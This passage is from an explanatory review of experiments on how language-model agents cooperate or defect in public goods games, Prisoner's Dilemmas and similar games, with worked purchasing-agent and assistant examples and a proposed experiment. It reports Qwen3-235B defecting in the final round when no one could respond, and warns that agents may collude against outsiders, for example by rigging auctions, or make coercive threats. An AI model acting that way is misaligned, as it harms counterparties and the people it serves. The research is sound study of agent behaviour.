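The prompt in those partner tests called the pot a "climate account" and included the instruction that the group must reach its target, but it didn't specify the model's own goal. Huynh and colleagues checked how much this mattered by having each model play with five copies of itself. The table gives the average contribution under three prompts at p = 0, where there is no risk and contributing only loses money.

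| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, plus a statement that only the agent's own cash matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Removing the moral language changed little, but stating a selfish goal nearly eliminated contributions by Claude and Gemini. Their original behaviour therefore reflected what they did without a stated goal. Grok ignored the stated goal, but its average contribution at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 fell from 35.1 to 20.6 when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing any rule. They ran the partner tests only with the original prompt, so Grok might not give 77% of its endowment to defectors with different wording.

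The payoffs had less influence than the prompt. A group does best by contributing nothing when the risk p is below one half and by just reaching the target when p is above it. Under the original prompt, four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, people were far more sensitive to risk. Half of their groups met the target at p = 0.9, but none did at p = 0.1. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly when asked which choice would pay more, but this didn't change how they played. When the prompt stated the selfish goal, GPT-5.6 Luna did respond to risk, contributing 7.7 units at p = 0.1 and 20.1 at p = 0.9.

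A prompt can also change how well a model's aggressive strategies perform. When Zúñiga Bolívar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticize and rewrite its own strategies, the average payoff of its aggressive strategies against cooperative ones rose from 1.89 to 2.82 per round. Mutual cooperation yields 3, so the rewritten strategies gave up little by being aggressive. They also behaved much more like the cooperative strategies, which suggests that their payoff rose partly because they defected less.

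Newer versions of a model are not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. The cooperative, aggressive and neutral strategies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fared almost identically in simulated evolution. The aggressive strategies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated with cooperative strategies 9% of the time, compared with 63% for those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one-shot games, GPT-4o cooperated about half of the time, whereas the newer GPT-5.2 nearly always defected. Cooperation rates are therefore specific to the model version, prompt and game tested.

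### CoopEval's comparison of four remedies

The one-shot result comes from *CoopEval* (2026), in which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues told every agent to maximize its own points. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price). All of the models except GPT-4o defected almost always, which is nearly the opposite of fixed cooperation. This was true of small and large models, with and without reasoning.

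Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in four ways that could make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- With reputation, agents get new partners each round and see the partner's recent record. A second version adds the records of the partner's earlier partners.
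- With mediation, players can let a third party move for them. Its plan is public, and might be to cooperate if everyone delegates and to defect otherwise.
- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their moves.

The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. A contract can make cooperation the better move whatever the other player does. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract requires a lone defector to pay the cooperator 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1.5, which is less than the 2 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector yields 1.5, which is more than the 1 from defecting.

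In this game, each act of cooperation takes 1 from the player and gives the partner 2. The population's average payoff, shown in the first column below, is therefore 1 plus the share of cooperative moves. The other columns show how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the agents achieved across all four games, first with equal numbers of each model and then after simulated selection.

| Setting | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Share of possible gain, equal mix of models | Share of possible gain, after selection |
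|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 83% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 80% | 100% |

The same models' cooperation rate rose from 10% to 77% under repetition, so their cooperation depends strongly on whether the partner can respond. It also depends on what the partner has done. In the reputation games, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against someone who had defected in the previous round.

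However, the language-model agents were poor at rewarding cooperation. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Extra information about earlier partners made this worse, although in theory it lets a player tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Models of reputation that assume a consistent social norm may therefore overestimate cooperation among language-model agents, at least when nobody gives them a norm to follow.

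Contracts and mediation worked best in mixed populations, but they required a third party to enforce payments or make moves for the players. Contracts also created new opportunities for exploitation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, with a large margin of error, compared with the 1 point each player would have received if all had defected.

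### Which agents gain when users copy success

Several of these studies also simulate what happens if users switch to the agents that earn the most. An agent that subsidizes defectors can then lose its users and disappear, whereas the fixed cooperators in the earlier models stay in the population however little they earn.

GPT-4o is the clearest example. In CoopEval's one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, it averaged 0.72 points, while the other agents averaged between 1.06 and 1.28. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point, so nearly all of what the others earned above that came from GPT-4o. When Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics, the defecting models exploited GPT-4o and displaced it, and the average payoff then fell to 1 because no agent was left to exploit.

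With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same process raised cooperation to nearly 100%. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B again did badly, this time because they often failed to cooperate when it would have benefited them. Qwen3-30B started well in the public goods game with contracts, ranking second in earnings in an equal mix of models, but it lost its advantage as the population changed and finished second from last.

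Zúñiga Bolívar simulated selection among strategies written by the same model, starting with four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents. If payoffs made no difference, each type would take over the population in a third of runs. Under the standard prompt, aggressive agents took over in only 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the Chinese models, the share ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cooperative and neutral agents usually displaced the aggressive ones because they cooperated with each other and retaliated against defectors.

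Chance mostly decided whether the cooperative or the neutral agents won, since the two behaved almost identically. When Zúñiga Bolívar used a different model to convert about a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies into code, the leading type switched in five of twelve cases. All five switches were between cooperative and neutral, and the share of aggressive takeovers changed by at most 4 percentage points.

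Mistakes weakened this protection. When each move had a 10% chance of going wrong, aggressive takeovers under the standard prompt rose from 2% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 44% for Qwen3-Max. Qwen's strategies had been among the strictest, and strict retaliation turns accidental defections into long feuds.

Selection favoured selfish agents when nobody could retaliate against a particular defector. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and gave it Collective or Selfish instructions, and who could copy each other's choices. The agents played in groups and saw only how many others had cooperated. In groups of 64, 81% to 91% of users ended up with Selfish agents, depending on the game. In the public goods game, 65% of users chose GPT-5.4 Mini with Selfish instructions, and the population achieved only 4% of the possible gain. In groups of four, 40% of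 users kept Collective agents, and the population achieved 65% of the possible gain.

Those two results differ in incentives as well as group size. In this public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, which makes defecting more tempting in the larger group. Conditional cooperation also works poorly there because an agent that stops contributing in response to one defector punishes everyone else too.

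Huynh and colleagues found that timing can also protect a defector. Qwen3-235B often contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth, when no one could respond. Two players in the same group face the same risk, so whoever contributes less always earns more. In a population of only six agents, selection therefore favoured Qwen over models that kept contributing. At p = 0.9, groups produced by selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random.

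In a population of 30 agents that met in changing groups, selection at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid exactly its share. Qwen's missing payments often made its groups fail, and its advantage over its partners mattered less when it also competed with agents from groups that had succeeded. Grok 4.20, the closest of the five models to a fixed cooperator, earned less than every other model it shared a group with.

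## Should a deployed agent cooperate unconditionally?

Most of the language-model agents that researchers have tested already stop helping defectors, so a developer who wants a fixed cooperator will usually have to build one on purpose. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. The agent meets defectors.
2. Its help reaches them.
3. The help improves their position relative to cooperators, or protects them when other people stop helping them.
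4. Other people respond by defecting.

If any of these is false, the agent doesn't make others less cooperative, though it may still waste its user's money. Han and colleagues warn that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every individual user, "their exploitation may become the rule".

### A purchasing agent and an assistant

Whether the premises hold depends on the agent's job. The table compares an agent that buys from the same sellers every week with an assistant that answers one-off requests from strangers.

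| Premise | Purchasing agent | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It meets defectors | Yes, some sellers cut corners | Yes, some askers never help anyone |
| Its help reaches them | Yes, as full payment and repeat orders | Yes, as answers |
| The help favours or protects them | Yes, cheating earns more than honest delivery | Usually not, because cooperators get the same answers |
| Others respond by defecting | Yes, if sellers treat all buyers alike | Only where the assistant replaces help that people give on conditions |

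Suppose the purchasing agent orders one part a week for 100. A sound part costs the seller 60 to make and is worth 150 to the buyer, while a shoddy one costs 40 and is worth 70. If the agent reorders every week regardless of quality, an honest seller earns 40 a week and a cheat earns 60. If it skips one order after each shoddy part, the cheat sells only every second week and averages 30 a week, less than the honest seller's 40.

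The harm spreads to other buyers if the seller makes one quality for everyone. Suppose a share α of orders comes from agents that always reorder, and the other buyers skip an order after each shoddy part. Cheating then earns 60α + 30(1 − α) a week, which exceeds 40 once α is above one third. Above that share, every buyer gets shoddy parts, including the careful ones. But a seller who can tell the buyers apart will cheat only those who tolerate it, so the users of agents that always reorder lose money and nobody else's behaviour changes.

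*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the general danger that when an agent commits inflexibly to cooperating, others adapt to exploit it. Its light-hearted example is the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" deal has been partly blamed for its bankruptcy.

The assistant, by contrast, may repair a spreadsheet formula for a stranger who never comes back, and then has no later chance to withhold help. Cooperators and defectors gain equally from such answers, so by the payoff sign test the answers give nobody a new reason to defect.

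The argument applies to the assistant only where it replaces conditional help between people. Suppose a forum's members answer questions only for people who also answer questions. One member needs ten answers a month, and contributing takes effort worth four answers to her, so she contributes to stay in good standing. If the assistant can supply seven of those answers, good standing is worth only three, which is less than the effort of contributing, and she has a reason to stop. If she does, she loses little on the seven questions the assistant can answer, but she loses the three answers that only people could have given.

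The evidence that people exploit machines is stronger than the evidence that they become less cooperative with each other as a result. Han and colleagues cite a review of more than 160 experiments with computer players, in which people behaved more selfishly towards such players and could learn to exploit them if they knew what they were facing. That supports the worry about the purchasing agent's user. The wider argument also requires people to become less cooperative with each other, which experiments have to measure separately.

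### What unconditional help has in its favour

People may copy an agent that always cooperates. Han and colleagues point to experiments with repeated dilemmas in which players who cooperated unconditionally stabilized cooperation among more self-interested people. This advantage probably matters little for the purchasing agent, because a seller can't copy a buyer's habit of paying promptly. It could matter more for an assistant that people see helping others every day, although they may also reason that a machine gives up nothing by helping.

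An agent that cooperates unconditionally also does not have to judge who is a defector, and even a low error rate in those judgements can mean that many of the people refused are cooperators. Suppose an assistant serves 2,000 people, 100 of whom are defectors, and misjudges 5% of each group. It refuses 95 defectors and 95 cooperators, so half of the people it refuses have done nothing wrong. A seller who loses an order by mistake can show delivery records and ask for another chance, but a stranger who asks the assistant a single question cannot, and may never learn why it refused.

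(Refusing a harmful request is another matter. An assistant that won't write a fraudulent email for anyone sets a condition on the request, not on the person, so it can still be unconditional in the sense used here.)

An agent that never withdraws cooperation cannot start a spiral of retaliation. Hammond and colleagues describe how one agent's overuse of a shared resource often leads others to take more. In a 2024 test of 15 language models that shared fisheries, pastures and limits on pollution, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. An agent that always held back would not add to the overuse, but it would leave more fish for those who take too many. Generous reciprocity, which forgives some defections, avoids most spirals of retaliation without letting defectors exploit the agent indefinitely.

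### Who pays, and did they agree?

When the purchasing agent keeps cooperating with a dishonest seller, the company that uses it loses money, at no loss to the developer. Each shoddy part leaves the company 30 worse off than if it had not ordered, and 80 worse off than if it had received a sound one. Over 52 weekly orders, the company ends up 4,160 worse off than it would have been with an honest seller. A company that installs an agent to buy parts has not agreed to subsidize dishonest sellers, and a developer who designs the agent to cooperate unconditionally should at least disclose it.

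The assistant's developer pays for the computing and decides how much to give away, so consent is less of a problem there, though subscribers may cover some of the expense through higher prices. Nobody asked the forum's members whether they would accept having questions go unanswered.

Hammond and colleagues warn that agents can produce disastrous results together even when each serves its own user faithfully. A developer therefore has some reason to make agents more cooperative than each user would choose.

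Such generosity is hard to sustain. Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that we can't assume every agent in an open system receives the same moral instruction, or that an instruction to sacrifice payoff will survive stronger pressure to optimize. Conditional cooperation requires less sacrifice from the user, because self-interest can be reason enough for the agent to start by cooperating. At the prices above, the company expects to gain 50 from a sound part and lose 30 on a shoddy one, so a trial order from an unknown seller is worth making as long as the chance of a shoddy part is below 62.5%.

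### Which condition should the agent use?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the basic case for making cooperation conditional. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, suppose one player can bind herself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so he cooperates, which solves the dilemma. If she instead binds herself to cooperate whatever he does, he gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so he defects.

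But she can keep that promise only if she can observe or predict what he does. Dafoe and colleagues note that conditional commitments by a single party are usually much harder to construct than unconditional ones. The available conditions differ mainly in the information they require.

| Condition | Information it needs | How it fails | How a defector can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past play | The partner's identity and a record of earlier encounters | It gives no guidance about strangers, and accidents can start feuds | Return under a new name, or behave well until the last deal |
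| Reputation | Reports from others and a shared rule for judging them | Reports are missing, wrong or hard to interpret | Plant good reports about oneself and bad ones about rivals |
| Predicted intention | Signals of intent, or access to the partner's code | Wrong predictions reward defectors and refuse cooperators | Fake the signals, or behave differently during a test |
| Signed contract | Clear terms, proof of what each side did, and an enforcer | Terms omit a case, or nobody can verify a breach | Draft lopsided terms or look for loopholes |
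| Similarity to oneself | Evidence that the partner decides in the same way | Agents overestimate how alike they are | Forge the evidence of similarity |

Past play is the best basis for the purchasing agent to decide whether to cooperate, because the agent sees the parts that each seller delivers. But Hammond and colleagues observe that whoever deploys software agents can easily create and destroy them, so a seller that cheats can return under a new identity. They recommend unique agent identifiers, which would also make reputation systems possible.

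Reputation can be used among strangers, but it requires agents to interpret more. It was the least effective of the four remedies that Tewolde and colleagues compared in CoopEval. Tewolde suggests this may be because remedies work better when an agent can easily see what they change. A contract states how the payoffs change, but under reputation, the language-model agents expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions in their written reasoning far more often than under any other remedy. He cautions that other versions of reputation might do better.

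Unlike people, software agents could predict a partner's intentions by reading each other's code or running copies of each other before dealing. Hammond and colleagues say that in theory this reduces the losses from mistrust, but that it has no practical applications yet. A seller also has good reasons not to publish its bargaining agent's code.

Contracts work only if somebody can verify performance. Suppose the seller posts a deposit and forfeits it if an inspector rejects a part. Cheating saves the seller 20 per part, so if inspectors make no mistakes, any deposit above 20 deters it. If they catch only half of the shoddy parts and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones, the deposit must exceed 20/(0.5 − 0.05), or about 44. Poor inspection makes contracts more expensive for honest sellers, who must post larger deposits and sometimes lose them.

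Similarity can support cooperation even in a single encounter between strangers. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice. Suppose the partner makes the same choice with probability s in a donation game. Cooperating then yields an expected sb − c, and defecting yields (1 − s)b, so by this reasoning the agent should cooperate when

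s > (1 + c/b) / 2.

With b = 3 and c = 1, s must exceed two thirds. Language-model agents don't yet apply this reasoning reliably. Tewolde reports that they generally cooperate more when told that their partner is similar, but that a similarity score from a meaningful evaluation has much the same effect as a random control. Whoever supplies the score could therefore obtain cooperation just by raising it.

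For one-off requests to an assistant, all five conditions are hard to justify. The assistant has no record of past play, agreeing on a contract would take longer than answering, and the remaining conditions require it to judge people on little evidence. It should generally help whoever asks, within its limits on harmful requests. The purchasing agent should make repeat orders depend on what the seller delivered.

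### An agent that helps those it takes to be like itself

In 2025, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, combined several of these conditions in one agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It infers what others value from what they do, and it cares about their payoffs only to the extent that it believes they follow the same rule. With one partner, it maximizes

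own payoff + p × partner's payoff,

where p is its current belief that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. It begins with p = 0.5. If it can pay 1 to give a partner 3, it helps whenever 3p is more than 1, so it helps a stranger.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its partner is a reciprocator like itself, a 25% chance that it is selfish, and a 25% chance that it is an unconditional altruist, and that 2.5% of moves go wrong. If the partner refuses to help at the first opportunity, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that it is a reciprocator to about 5%, and the agent stops helping. If the partner helps, the probability rises to 66%. The agent also considers what the partner believed at the time. If someone had just refused to help the partner, the partner's own refusal counts much less against it, because a reciprocator would have done the same.

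Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in games that never repeated exactly, because the costs, benefits and number of options varied. Against selfish and altruistic players in a population of ten, it became the most common type once pairs met at least three times, but selfish players won in shorter games. With nine rounds, it withstood error rates of almost 30%. It could also cooperate in one-off encounters if enough of them were public, but it was more fragile when observers saw different things. Selfish players won once 7.5% of observations were wrong.

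In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent outcompeted standard strategies, including Tit for Tat and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, under most of the conditions tested. It tolerates errors better because it weighs its partner's whole record, so it is more likely to treat a long-standing partner's single defection as an accident than a stranger's.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues claim that their agent's behaviour is a signal that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it". This claim is too strong for a deployed agent. A seller could return nine small favours at a cost of 1 each and then cheat on a tenth deal worth 50. None of the rival strategies in the simulations includes a planned betrayal like this. The agent's initial beliefs also cover every type of player in the simulation, but a deployed agent will meet types that its developer did not anticipate.

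The agent also values only its own kind, so it stops helping anyone it recognizes as an unconditional altruist. Among such agents, a machine that always cooperates would eventually receive no help in return. This protects reciprocity by discouraging the spread of unconditional cooperation, but few developers would want an assistant that refuses to help its most generous users.

### Withholding help and imposing a penalty

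The Bayesian Reciprocator punishes only by withholding help. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that reversing the sign on the partner's payoff would turn it into an agent that gives up some of its own payoff to make others worse off. Withholding help and doing harm can have very different consequences when the agent is mistaken. If the purchasing agent mistakes a sound part for a shoddy one and skips an order, the seller misses a profit of 40. If it instead refuses to pay for the part, the seller loses 60 and has a grievance to act on.

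Withholding cooperation is also cheaper than suing. Skipping an order from a cheat saves the company 30, whereas a lawsuit takes money and time. But withholding deters only those who want what the agent offers, and a seller with plenty of other customers may not care about one lost order.

Penalties can affect such a seller, and Dafoe and colleagues stress that punishment is often critical for sustaining cooperation. They give the example of a legal contract, where each side agrees in advance to a penalty for breaking it. An agent that invents its own penalty doesn't have that consent. Hammond and colleagues add that an agent able to commit to penalties can also make credible threats, and they call for carefully calibrated punishments rather than vengeful ones. A reasonable default is to let an agent decide for itself whether to withhold future help, but to let it impose penalties only under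 terms the other side accepted beforehand.

### What researchers recommend

Dafoe and colleagues want AI researchers to develop languages for writing conditional commitments, along with better reputation systems and trusted third parties. They also warn that agents that cooperate well with each other can exclude outsiders or collude against them, and that the skills that make promises credible also make threats credible. They suspect that contracts, which need everyone's consent, favour cooperation over coercion more than one-sided commitments do, but they leave the question open.

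The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues focuses more on deployment. Besides agent identifiers, it recommends testing agents with a wide range of partners, including malicious ones, because an agent that does well with similar agents may fail with different ones. It also proposes commitments that agents can renegotiate when circumstances change, human involvement in high-stakes decisions, and ways to monitor agents without exposing their users' private data.

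Tewolde focuses on the rules under which agents interact rather than on the agents themselves, since a platform's designer may not control the agents' goals. He proposes "mechanism cards", modelled on the documents that AI companies publish about their models. A card would describe what a remedy requires, its theoretical guarantees, how it performed, and any safety failures testers observed. He also warns against assuming that more cooperation is inherently safer. A purchasing agent that cooperates with every other agent would presumably also join rival buyers in rigging an auction.

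None of these works recommends unconditional cooperation as a general policy. However, the two earlier ones survey problems and proposals, and the experiments Tewolde describes include only language models, so they don't show how human cooperation changes when such agents arrive.

### A test a developer could run

Han and colleagues call for experiments that mix people with AI agents and vary the proportion of agents. A developer could adapt this to a planned product by comparing groups with no agents, groups with agents that always cooperate, and groups with agents that cooperate only under the proposed condition.

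In groups of 20, agents could fill 2, 6 or 10 places (10%, 30% or 50%). That makes seven versions of the experiment, one without agents and six that combine the three shares with the two kinds of agent. The main outcome should be how often people cooperate with other people. People's cooperation with agents should be counted separately, and the agents' own moves should be left out of both counts.

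The game should match the deployment. For the purchasing agent, it should be a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the same pairs meet repeatedly. For the assistant, it could be a game in which people decide whether to help each other based on reputation, and the agents also offer help. A one-shot donation game would suit neither, because fixed cooperators don't change the payoff gap between cooperating and defecting. Participants should know which players are machines if customers will know, and they need enough rounds to learn how the machines behave. They should see other players' choices and earnings only if customers would, since this information determines how much they can copy one another.

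People in the same group influence each other, so sample size should be counted in groups. Suppose the human cooperation rate varies between groups with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, detecting a 20-point difference between two versions takes about 16 groups per version, or 1,664 people in all. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 63 groups per version, or 6,552 people in all. A small developer could start with only the share it expects to reach.

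Conditional agents help less often than unconditional ones, so any difference in results might come from how much they help rather than whom they help. Adding a version with agents that refuse just as often as the conditional ones, but at random, would separate the two effects. With agents making up 30% of each group, this version would need another 224 people for 16 groups.

| Human cooperation compared with groups that have no agents | What it suggests |
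|---|---|
| Lower with unconditional agents, but not with conditional ones | The argument against unconditional cooperation holds in this setting |
| Higher with unconditional agents than with conditional ones | The example they set outweighs the subsidy to defectors |
| Higher with a few unconditional agents, lower with many | The developer should reconsider the policy as the product spreads |
| Equally high with conditional agents and with random refusal | The condition itself adds nothing |

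The developer should decide before the experiment how large a fall in human cooperation would rule out a policy, and should record how often the conditional agents refuse to cooperate with cooperators. People should replace the agents in the last rounds. If cooperation then collapses in groups that had looked successful, people had come to rely on the agents to deal with defectors.
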